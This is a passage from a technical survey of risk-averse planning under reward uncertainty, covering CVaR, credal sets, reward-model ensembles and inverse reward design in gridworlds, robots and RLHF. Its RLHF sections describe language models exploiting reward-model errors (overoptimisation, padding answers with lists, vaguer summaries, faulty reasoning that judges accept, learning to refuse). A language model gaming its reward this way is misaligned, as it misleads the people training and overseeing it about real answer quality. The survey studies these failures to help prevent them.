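| New images | Single network | 1-of-20, whole collection | 1-of-20, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | under 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |

The agent was far more cautious when it planned for one image at a time. When it plans for a collection, the worst network is the one with the lowest average over thousands of images, and that network may be optimistic about any particular boot. When it plans for one image, the worst network is the one most pessimistic about that image. Lavaland's per-step rule was more cautious than its whole-path rule for a similar reason. When the 1-of-20 agent did not ask for help with a letter, the letter usually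 resembled a digit, such as "o" or "s". The agent wasn't cautious about everything, since it asked for help with new digits at most 2% of the time.

The next task has no option with a constant reward. Choosing digit a gives a reward of a + 1 if it is correct and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Choosing 0 therefore gives +1 or −0.22, while choosing 9 gives +10 or −1.22. If all ten digits are equally likely, every choice has an average reward of −0.1, so only a risk-averse agent has a reason to prefer low numbers. When shown clothing instead of digits, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower numbers than the risk-neutral ones, and the 5-of-10 agent fell in between.

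Another version restores the help action but makes its value depend on the image. Asking for help earns +0.05 if a signal in the image is on and −1.22, the same as the worst wrong answer, if it is off. The cautious agents asked for help with clothing when the signal was on and switched to low numbers when it was off. They had learned when asking for help was safe, whereas a fixed rule such as "ask for help with anything unfamiliar" would have ignored the signal.

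More uncertainty did not always produce more caution. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the first task with slightly noisy rewards and different amounts of training data. With 10% of the digits, lowering k increased requests for help even more than it did with the full dataset. With 1%, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks had not yet learned that help earns a small, steady reward, so the agent was uncertain about every option and could not identify a safe one.

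The approach also assumes that the safe option stays safe on unfamiliar inputs. The networks all predict that help is worth +0.25 on a picture of a boot, although none has seen evidence about boots. If help were harmful there, the networks would all be making the same error, and the 1-of-20 agent would still choose help.

The last task is a driving gridworld with a two-lane road between ditches. The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch space, and loses twice its speed if it hits an obstacle. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches. In the test, they also appear on the road. As k fell, the cars drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and were moving more slowly when they hit them. The risk-neutral cars almost always drove at full speed.

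The result is encouraging because nobody told the agent that slowing down was safe. But the training data showed that obstacles reduce reward, and some networks generalised this from obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road. This is easier than recognising a hazard unlike anything in training. Mohammedalamen and colleagues defined no true reward for the new situations and judged the behaviour by eye, so the experiment does not measure how much reward the agent lost by driving more slowly.

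The method also needs a known model of how actions change the world and a table of every state. Training the 2,000 networks for the small driving world took about 833 hours of processor time, while planning took minutes. Removing the hand-built labels shifted most of the work to training the networks.

### When a hazard has never caused a crash

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that know the reward function, including how bad a crash would be, but don't know how likely a crash is. It represents this uncertainty with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that the data leave plausible.

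The main map is a grid with 64 free cells. A car can reach its goal by a direct route of eight steps, three of them through hazard cells, or by a detour of 26 steps. Each hazard cell causes a crash 10% of the time, so about 27% of drives on the direct route end in a crash. The car loses 1 per step, loses 8 if it crashes, and gains 40 at the goal. The direct route has an expected return of 20.4, and the detour always returns 14.

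The car plans from a fixed dataset with 1,000 visits to each ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 visits to each hazard cell. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

- The expected-reward agent estimates each cell's crash probability as crashes divided by visits and maximises average return.
- The point-estimate CVaR agent uses the same estimates but maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of drives (α = 0.90).
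- The credal agent also maximises CVaR over the worst 10%, but under the least favourable crash probabilities in its credal sets.

A cell's credal set contains every crash probability that explains the observations at least 15% as well as the best estimate. The table covers the case where no recorded visit ended in a crash. The last row follows from the limits for the three cells on the direct route.

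| Visits to each hazard cell, no crashes | 1 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit of the credal set | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Highest plausible crash chance on the direct route | 99.7% | 51% | 25% |

CVaR fails with the point estimate because a risk measure can only emphasise outcomes that have nonzero probability. With an estimated crash probability of zero, every drive on the direct route returns 32, so the mean, the worst 10% and even the worst case are all 32. The CVaR agent takes the direct route because 32 is higher than the 14 for the detour. A larger α would not help. Estimates of zero are common, since a cell that causes a crash on 10% of visits has a 43% chance of causing none in eight visits.

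With the credal set, the highest plausible crash chance is still 25% after twenty clean visits to each cell. At that chance, the worst 10% of drives are all crashes, so the agent takes the detour. This agent never crashed, however many observations it had. The expected-reward agent averaged a return of 19.1 and crashed on 27% of drives. The point-estimate CVaR agent became safe only once the data contained enough crashes.

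Löhr and colleagues found the same pattern on a map with 8,126 free cells. The direct route passes through twelve hazard cells, with a total crash probability of 13.5%. The point-estimate CVaR agent took that route with up to 67 observations per hazard cell. It still crossed the hazard in 73% of datasets with 90 observations per cell, and was safe with 167 or more. The credal agent took the detour from the first observation.

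The agent needs both the credal sets and CVaR. With enough observations, the sets shrink towards the true probability of 10%, and an agent that maximised the average return would reasonably take the direct route. CVaR still keeps the car on the detour. Whether it should is a question of values, because the detour lowers the average return by 6.4 points.

The experiment shows that it is dangerous to estimate a rare event's probability as zero, but it doesn't show that an agent needs credal sets instead of a posterior to avoid this mistake. With a uniform prior over the crash probability, the estimate after n clean visits is 1/(n + 2). After twenty visits, that is 4.5% per cell and 13% for the direct route, enough to fill the worst 10% of outcomes with crashes. A CVaR agent using this simple estimate would therefore also take the detour.

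The credal agent also needs plenty of data about the detour to succeed. Even after 1,000 clean visits, each ordinary cell keeps a small plausible crash probability, and these add up to 4.6% over the detour. With far fewer visits, the detour would look dangerous too. If the hazard cells were harmless, the agent would, by calculation, need roughly 80 clean visits to each before it used the direct route.

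### Counting similar inputs

Visits are easy to count in a grid, but a camera rarely records the same image twice. For such inputs, Löhr and colleagues use a trained network's internal representation to find similar training examples, and give closer ones more weight. An input with few close neighbours gets a wide credal set. When they corrupted images of blood cells, these sets widened as the network's accuracy fell, while those from ensembles and other existing methods widened only slightly.

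They also simulated a hospital that must choose whether to send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries a penalty of 20, and the training data included only about six septic patients from an unusual subgroup. Compared with a standard network that minimises the average penalty, the credal method reduced the average penalty for the worst 10% of decisions from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same decision rule to an ensemble's credal sets also reduced the penalty for the worst decisions, but the overall average was about three times as high because it admitted nearly everyone to intensive care.

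The credal method's tail cost stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 when the researchers varied the number of these unusual septic patients in the training data from 0 to 120. This test comes closer to an unforeseen hazard than the gridworld does, although the cost table still includes sepsis. The method works only if the network represents the new case differently from familiar ones. If it represents lava and red soil the same way, examples of red soil will count as evidence about lava.

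### Evidence from robots and vehicles

Researchers have tested CVaR planners on robots, but mostly for uncertainty about the ground or the robot's movement. Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026) report in *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* that CVaR planning under uncertainty about how wheels interact with terrain reduced risk by more than 97% in simulation and hardware experiments. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) predicts a distribution of terrain risk and adds its CVaR to the cost of reaching the goal.

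Research on off-road driving comes closer to studying uncertainty about the reward, because some vehicles learn their costs from people's driving. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict costs along with their uncertainty. Changing the vehicle's risk tolerance changed how it handled slopes and tall grass. The researchers criticise earlier work for seldom testing such cost maps on physical hardware. Nobody seems to have run the mud experiment on a physical vehicle yet, deliberately leaving a terrain out of the demonstrations.

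*TravSUITE* (2026) also learns costs by inverse reinforcement learning and calculates CVaR separately for each cell of the map. Adding up these values along a route can be too pessimistic in the same way as the per-step minimum. The method partly offsets this by gradually raising the level of caution when the vehicle is fast and lowering it when the vehicle is slow, so a slow vehicle eventually accepts more risk. This helps if the vehicle has slowed down for harmless grass, but a vehicle that has stopped in front of a real hazard would also accept more risk.

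Too much caution can stop a robot altogether. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that had to walk up a ramp and over grass with hidden cones. The risk was in the outcomes of its movements, not in the reward function. With the most cautious policy, trained to improve the average of the worst 5% of outcomes (the 5% CVaR), the robot did not advance on the ramp or after a cone trapped its foot. With a policy trained on the worst 25%, it took larger steps and got over the cones. With a policy trained without CVaR, it was faster but more likely to lose its balance.

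The quadruped can choose between policies by trying them and comparing the rewards it receives. This works for stumbles, because the robot can get up and try again, but it offers little protection against a hazard that destroys the robot on first contact, or one that the reward function doesn't penalise.

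## Worst-case scores from several reward models in language-model training

Developers of language models have the same problem as the engineer with the lava robot, because they can't write down a rule for what makes an answer good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they instead train the language model to earn high scores from a reward model that learned from people's comparisons of answers. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the approach remains attractive for open-ended tasks because no program can check those answers.

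The comparisons cover only the kinds of answers that people saw. Training leads the language model to write new kinds of answers, and more of those that the reward model scores too highly. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as measured by a separate judge, improves and then falls. RLHF steers the language model towards whatever mistakes the reward model makes, whereas a robot encounters lava only if there is lava on its map.

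### Scoring one answer with five models

The cautious remedy is to train several reward models, often five, and treat each as one sample from the posterior. One rule gives an answer the lowest of the models' scores. Another takes the mean score and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement between the models. The made-up example below uses a multiple of one half.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
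|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains invented facts | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | −3 | −1.0 |
| Short and correct | 0.8 from every model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Needlessly written as a list | 1.5 from every model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks the answer with invented facts above the correct answer, because four of the five models failed to detect the inventions. Both cautious rules reverse that order. But all three rules rank the answer with the needless list above the correct answer, because all five models score lists too highly.

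The minimum here works like the per-step rule in Lavaland, since a different reward model can give the lowest score for each answer. BROIL would average each model's scores over all the answers and then look at the worst models. With five equally weighted models, CVaR equals the minimum whenever α is 0.8 or higher.

### Reward models that differ only by seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a set-up from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. The gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In most experiments, the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data, varying only the random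 seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

The experiments used the reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated up to 12,500 answers to a prompt, and the reward models' scores determined which one was selected. In reinforcement learning, the PPO algorithm trained the language model on the scores.

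With best-of-n, the final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules alone only reduced overoptimisation, but they removed it when combined with a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model's answer probabilities move away from their starting values. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

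The next table helps to separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of simply having five models. It gives the percentage of comparisons, after training on noisy labels, in which the gold model scored an ensemble's answer higher than a single reward model's.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
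| 7 million parameters | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

An ensemble no better than a single model would score 50. With best-of-n, the plain mean achieved most of the improvement, which therefore came mainly from averaging out individual models' errors. With PPO, at least half of the improvement required the penalty. When PPO trained on the mean of reward models trained on noisy labels, disagreement between the models grew about 2.5-fold, but with a variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. This suggests that PPO was exploiting individual models' errors and that the penalty largely stopped it.

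The set-up favoured ensembles because random label flips, unlike many human mistakes, have no pattern that all five reward models could learn. Coste and colleagues also trained the reward models with the ordinary comparison loss, which leaves each model's zero point arbitrary, so the minimum score could partly reflect differences in zero points.

### Different pretraining, same mistakes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used comparisons made by people and varied the reward models more. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

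All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed much more when choosing the best of many answers. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest models from different pretraining runs gave the same one the highest score only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run.

The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer above an unselected answer from the language model. The ensembles chose from 64 summaries of Reddit posts or from 32 assistant replies.

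| Scoring with the largest reward models | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Using reward models from different pretraining runs helped more than combining their scores cautiously. Taking the minimum score did worse than taking the mean in every pairing, although cautious rules did slightly better with the smallest reward models on summaries.

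Cautious scoring brought no clear benefit in RLHF either. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with the smallest reward models on summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score by 1.33 with a single reward model, 0.47 with the mean of five separately pretrained models, and 0.71 with that mean minus the standard deviation. Label noise is a likely reason these results conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, who found that noisy labels made their reward models disagree much more from the start. A penalty on disagreement then has more to correct.

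Ensembles whose members had different pretraining still failed when all the members shared an error. In the human comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies contained lists. After RLHF with the ensemble, roughly half of the replies did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped figures, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Language models trained with individual reward models had the same problems, so taking the minimum of the reward models' scores would probably not have prevented them.

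An exact posterior would have left the effect of an unseen feature as uncertain as it was in the prior. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that their five reward models instead all extrapolated in the same wrong way when answers were far from the training data. The models' scores were similar there despite the lack of evidence, so the similarity did not indicate safety.

### Measuring uncertainty more carefully

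Training five complete reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts several linear scoring layers on one shared network and uses the lowest score. This saves memory but makes the layers more likely to share errors, because they all use the same features.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the scoring rules are all special cases or approximations of the entropic risk measure, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], which Javed and colleagues tried in place of CVaR. Here r is the uncertain reward, and β is the inverse of their a, so a smaller β means more caution. The measure approaches the minimum reward as β approaches zero and the mean as β grows. If the rewards follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β).

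That approximation can fail badly when the scores don't follow a bell curve. For the answer with invented facts, at β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −2.6, while the variance rule gives −7, even though no reward model scored the answer below −3. Five models are also too few to estimate the variance well. Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's typical error at 71%, and by the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models. They suggest CVaR when the rewards have a heavy lower tail, but their paper contains no experiments.

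A Bayesian scoring layer avoids the need to train an ensemble. As in Bayesian REX, a frozen network computes the features, and the method computes an approximate Gaussian posterior over their weights. If a feature never differs between the options being compared, its weight keeps its prior uncertainty, as the lava weight did. The method cannot capture uncertainty about differences that the frozen features don't represent.

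*RewardUQ* (2026) compared this method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to produce varied scores. The researchers trained on up to about 273,000 comparisons, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the two most computationally demanding methods only up to 4 billion. They rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

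The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings, but worse than an ensemble of small scoring networks on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method, and the methods with frozen features did much better when the starting model had already been trained to score answers. Larger models brought diminishing improvements, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

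These tests used ordinary comparisons from a standard benchmark, not answers from a language model trained to exploit the reward. The shared preference for lists suggests that a method can be well calibrated on ordinary comparisons but overconfident on such answers. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out RLHF, so its ranking is weak evidence of which method would prevent overoptimisation.

### Recent training results

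Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared two kinds of worst case in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used one reward model and assumed that its scores for a prompt could be wrong by a total of up to δ. The standard method maximises the lowest average score possible under such errors, while theirs applies Savage's regret rule to the same set of possible scores.

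If three answers score 3, 2 and 0 and δ is 4, the standard method gives the first two a probability of 50% each, even though the first scored higher. The regret method gives them 62.5% and 37.5%, so it still hedges between them but favors the higher-scoring answer.

The researchers turned the regret method into a small bonus added to the reward in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which trains a language model by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. The table gives the highest gold-model score during training.

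| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 |
| GRPO, no allowance for error | 1.27 |
| PPO, no allowance for error | 1.20 |
| Standard worst case | 0.79 |

The standard worst-case method did much worse than ignoring uncertainty. This is evidence against that form of pessimism, but taking the minimum over several reward models might not do as badly, because an ensemble lowers scores only where its members disagree. Training also has to stop at the right moment to get the peak score, and finding that moment requires a reliable judge.

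*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that using models from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Four language models from different families, including the one being trained, judged solutions to grade-school maths problems. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities of answering "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found faulty reasoning patterns that most of the judges accepted. Using the lowest score as the reward might have helped if one judge had consistently rejected those patterns, but the experiment used only the average.

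Taking the minimum of several judges' scores makes it more likely that a good answer is wrongly rejected. If each of five judges independently rejects 10% of good answers, about 41% of good answers will be rejected by at least one judge. When all the judges reject the same good answer, no way of combining their scores can correct the error. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and using several judges does not prevent this.

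One way to counter errors that the reward models share is to penalise unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers unlike those the language model typically writes. This can lower an answer's score even when every reward model rates it highly, but it may also lower the score of an unusually good answer.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also apply CVaR to language models, but the tail they improve consists of the worst responses under a single reward model. Like RAIL, they protect against unlucky outcomes but not against a mistaken reward. For example, if the reward model overrates lists, reformatting a bad reply as a list can raise its score enough to move it out of the tail.

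### Answer quality and contact with a hazard

The robot experiments counted how often a robot entered terrain that the evidence gave no information about. The language-model experiments mostly measure average quality or win rates, which rare harm barely affects. If a change in training raised the win rate from 85% to 90% but made one answer in a thousand dangerous, the dangerous answers would lower the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

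The measurements also depend on a judge that can be wrong, whereas a program can check whether a robot's path touched lava. Eisenstein and colleagues' usual judge had learned from the same human comparisons as the reward models. When they replaced it with a language model that had not learned from them, they found more reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues' count of lists is closer to the robot experiments, because it tracks one specific behaviour that nobody asked for. In a language-model version of Lavaland, researchers would leave one kind of harmful answer out of the human comparisons, then count how often the trained model gave it. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues ran such a test, so their results show that ensembles can improve typical answers, but not how well ensembles prevent an unforeseen harmful one.

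## Hazards that cautious planning misses and benefits it gives up

Taking the lowest of five reward models' scores does not correct a bias toward lists if all five models share it. Similarly, a robot that plans over sampled reward functions avoids a hazard only if at least one of them penalises it, and several things can keep such functions out of the sample.

### When no candidate is right

Inverse reward design needs a prior that includes the true reward or a close approximation, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubted that a terrain map of plain colour values could provide one. Working through their example shows that the result can be worse than a poor fit. Suppose the target is yellow, grass is green, dirt is brown and lava is red, and the reward is a weighted sum of a square's red, green and blue values. Yellow on a screen is a mix of red and green, so the target scores the red weight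 plus the green weight, while grass scores only the green weight. Any candidate reward that gives the target a higher score than grass must therefore have a positive red weight.

| Terrain | Red | Green | Intended reward | Reward with weights of 1.2 on red and −0.2 on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dirt | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.66 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Lava | 1 | 0 | −10 | +1.2 |

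Every candidate that prefers the target to grass also rewards lava, and if it penalises grass, it rates lava above the target. Planning for the worst candidate doesn't help, because that candidate also rewards lava. The target contains red, so red isn't an unseen feature whose weight keeps its prior. The problem doesn't show up on the training map either, because the weights in the table rank the three familiar terrains correctly.

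*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that methods like these estimate which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is. It proposes inferring β together with the reward. If a person's behaviour looks random under every candidate, the inferred β is low and the robot learns little from that behaviour.

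Suppose a person chooses ten times between two movements of a robot arm. One candidate reward favours movement A by 1 each time, and an equally probable one favours B by 1. She is actually trying to keep a cup upright, which neither candidate rewards, and she happens to choose A six times. If the robot fixes β at 10, the odds for the first candidate become e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to one. If it also allows for β = 0.1, her mixed choices fit that value far better, and the first candidate's probability is only 55%.

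Bobu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a real robot arm that could represent only its distance from the table. When a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, the version with a fixed β learned a false preference about the table and started oscillating. The other version compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed the table distance equally. The person's pushes were inefficient by that standard, so the arm mostly ignored them.

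This suits a cautious planner, because ignoring the evidence keeps the posterior close to the prior, which still includes the bad candidates. But as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, a candidate can explain a person's behaviour well even when she wants something outside the candidate set, and this happens more often as the set grows. The colour map is such a case. Its candidates explain the training behaviour, so β would stay high.

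### Hazards with familiar features

A large candidate set doesn't help if lava and dirt have the same features, because every reward function then gives them the same reward. When their features differ, the amount of caution depends on the distance between them. Suppose the relevant weights have independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in reward between a lava square and a dirt square then has a standard deviation equal to the distance between their features. If the average difference is zero, its CVaR at α = 0.95 is about −2.06 times that distance. At a distance of 5, the CVaR is about −10, which justifies a detour of ten squares if each extra square lowers the reward by 1. At a distance of 0.1, it is only about −0.2, so the robot won't go even one square out of its way to avoid the lava.

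One solution is for a person to teach the robot the missing feature. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method for this called Feature Expansive Reward Learning. The person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to one side of it. A neural network learns a quantity that falls along each movement, and the reward can then include that quantity. This works for hazards that somebody has recognised.

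Keeping the raw sensor readings is a more general solution, since it doesn't require anyone to name the hazard. But shadows and wet leaves can also produce readings far from the training examples. A robot with richer features misses fewer hazards but also avoids more harmless things.

### A wrong model of the person

The posterior also depends on a model of how people make mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator who dislikes marsh once cuts across the corner of one by accident. This is worth 1 less than going round under her true reward function, but 1 more under a rival candidate that rewards crossing marsh. The two candidates were equally probable before the demonstration. The robot must now choose between going round a wide marsh, which scores 0, and crossing it, which scores −10 under the true reward function and +2 under the rival.

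| Assumed β | Posterior probability of the true reward | CVaR of crossing, α = 0.95 | Chance that 2,000 independent samples include the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | −10 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 4.7% | −9.4 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.005% | +2.0 | 9% |

One slip is enough to send a cautious robot into the marsh when β = 10. Brown and colleagues used β = 10 on their red-and-white grid, but the effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards.

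In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed rationality level β rises. They recommend erring on the low side when β is uncertain. They also estimated β by first asking people to pursue a known reward function. In simulated gridworlds, this worked about as well as knowing the true β.

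Fitting β also reduced the damage from some systematic errors, including short-sightedness, but not from excessive optimism. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations they gave using deliberately slippery controls. Ghosal and colleagues judged each posterior by planning for its mean, so these results don't show how a cautious planner would behave.

A low β can also create a problem of its own. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assuming the wrong amount of randomness simply rescales the inferred reward. If a demonstrator's true β is five times the assumed value, the inferred weights are five times too large. That is harmless when it affects every weight equally, but an unseen lava weight keeps its prior. Suppose dirt really costs 1 per square, and the worst candidate puts lava at −10. A detour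 of six extra squares costs 6, so the cautious robot should take it. With dirt apparently costing 5 per square, the detour costs 30 and the robot crosses the lava. (This requires plenty of demonstrations and a prior that allows such large weights.)

Systematic errors are harder to handle because they recur in every demonstration. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a demonstrator who looks at most four steps ahead, so she goes to a nearby reward and misses a better one beyond that range. A robot that assumes she is nearly rational infers that the distant reward can't be much better, and more demonstrations would only strengthen that conclusion. *Priors Matter* (2025), which studies a different learning method, notes that a wrong likelihood can produce wrong credible sets even with unlimited data. The posterior becomes narrow around the wrong reward and loses its tail of bad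 outcomes.

No model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues, so it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that for any dataset with continuous actions, one can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This demonstrator departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, so they consider the case unlikely in practice.

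They also proved a more reassuring result. If the log-likelihood of each action curves downwards in every reward parameter by at least some amount c, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour. Their experiments with gridworlds and a lunar-landing game fit this pattern. When they built a model from ten people's play, the reward error fell as the robot's assumptions moved closer to that model.

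This bound is the strongest argument against the worry about imperfect models, but it doesn't cover unseen hazards. The likelihood doesn't depend on an unseen feature's weight, so its curvature with respect to that weight is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Each experiment also had only one unknown reward parameter and measured the error of a single best estimate rather than the accuracy of a posterior's tail.

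Carelessness about one feature may be easier to detect. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) relies on the fact that a feature varies little across demonstrations when people attend to it and widely when they neglect it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, replaces the posterior for neglected features with a flat distribution, which would restore the bad tail for a cautious planner. It also uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant, and concentrates their weights near zero. If the language model wrongly judged a hazard irrelevant, the planner would have no reason to be careful about it.

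### Samples that miss the bad tail

Even with a correct posterior, a planner can fail if its samples include none of the reward functions under which its plan does badly. If those reward functions have total probability p, the chance that N independent samples all miss them is (1 − p)^N.

| Probability of the bad set | 20 samples | 100 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | almost 0 |
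| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 13.5% |

Javed and colleagues planned with 20 sampled reward functions in their tasks with inferred rewards, while Brown and colleagues used 2,000. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one reward function from a set with total probability p, a planner needs about 3/p samples, which is 300 when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

A small sample can also make the planner too cautious, depending on which reward functions it happens to draw. Suppose a set of reward functions with a total probability of 0.1% gives a return of −500. The set should contribute −10 to the CVaR at α = 0.95. With 100 samples, the planner usually misses the set, which then contributes nothing. But if it draws one member, that sample gets a probability of 1% and contributes −100, ten times too much.

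Brown and colleagues kept only every fifth step of their MCMC walk to make neighbouring samples less alike. If successive kept samples still had a correlation of 0.9, 2,000 of them would estimate an average about as well as 105 independent samples. The chance of missing a set of reward functions with 1% posterior probability would then rise to roughly 35%, from almost zero with 2,000 independent samples. A random walk may also never reach a region of bad rewards if it has to cross a very improbable region to get there.

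This problem is fairly easy to fix for unseen features. Their weights keep their prior distribution, so if that prior is independent of the other weights, a program can sample from it directly. BROIL's linear program also accepts a different probability for each sample. A modeller who knows which feature to worry about could therefore draw half the samples from the region where lava is very bad and give each of those a correspondingly small probability.

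### Lava and the pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids good things, such as "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. If neither gold nor lava appeared in training and both have the same prior, their rewards have the same posterior distribution. Any rule that depends only on this distribution, including maximising the average reward, must treat them alike.

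How much a planner loses by avoiding both good and bad new things depends on how often they are good. If half are worth +10 and half −10, avoiding them all loses nothing on average. If 95% are worth +1 and 5% are worth −10, each is worth 0.45 on average, and a planner that maximises CVaR alone gives that up every time. A robot that moves between houses will meet many harmless carpets and toys for each danger, so these losses add up.

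Sometimes the planner can't avoid new things because every route contains one. It then has to compare hazards it has no evidence about, so the prior determines the result. Suppose one route crosses two squares of one new terrain, while another crosses one square each of two different new terrains. The terrains' weights are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and +1.

| Route | Worst case | CVaR, α = 0.95 | Chance of meeting a lethal terrain, if each is lethal with probability 10% |
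|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares of one terrain | −2 | −1.90 | 10% |
| One square each of two terrains | −2 | −1.58 | 19% |

Worst-case planning rates the routes equally. CVaR favours the mixed route, since the two terrains are unlikely to both be very bad. This is sensible if bad ground merely slows the robot down. If one square can destroy it, the mixed route is nearly twice as dangerous. Rewards between −1 and +1 cannot represent destruction, so the planner treats it as an ordinary loss.

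### Choosing λ

Brown and colleagues criticise pure worst-case planning for avoiding a new patch of red flooring just because it might be lava. BROIL addresses this by giving the average some weight, λ. If staying away scores 0, and entering has a positive average E and a negative CVaR of −C, the robot enters when λ is greater than C/(E + C). Three made-up cases show when this helps.

| New thing | Average | CVaR | Robot enters if λ exceeds |
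|---|---|---|---|
| Floor pattern, for a vacuuming robot | +2 | −3 | 0.6 |
| Object in the road, for a car | +2 | −1,000 | 0.998 |
| Gold or lava, weight spread evenly around zero | 0 | −9.5 | never |

The first two rows are BROIL's best case. With λ = 0.9, the vacuuming robot crosses the pattern and the car avoids the object. The same λ works for both because the rewards reflect how serious the consequences are. Scaling every weight vector to length one removes much of this information, so the modeller has to compensate by adjusting λ.

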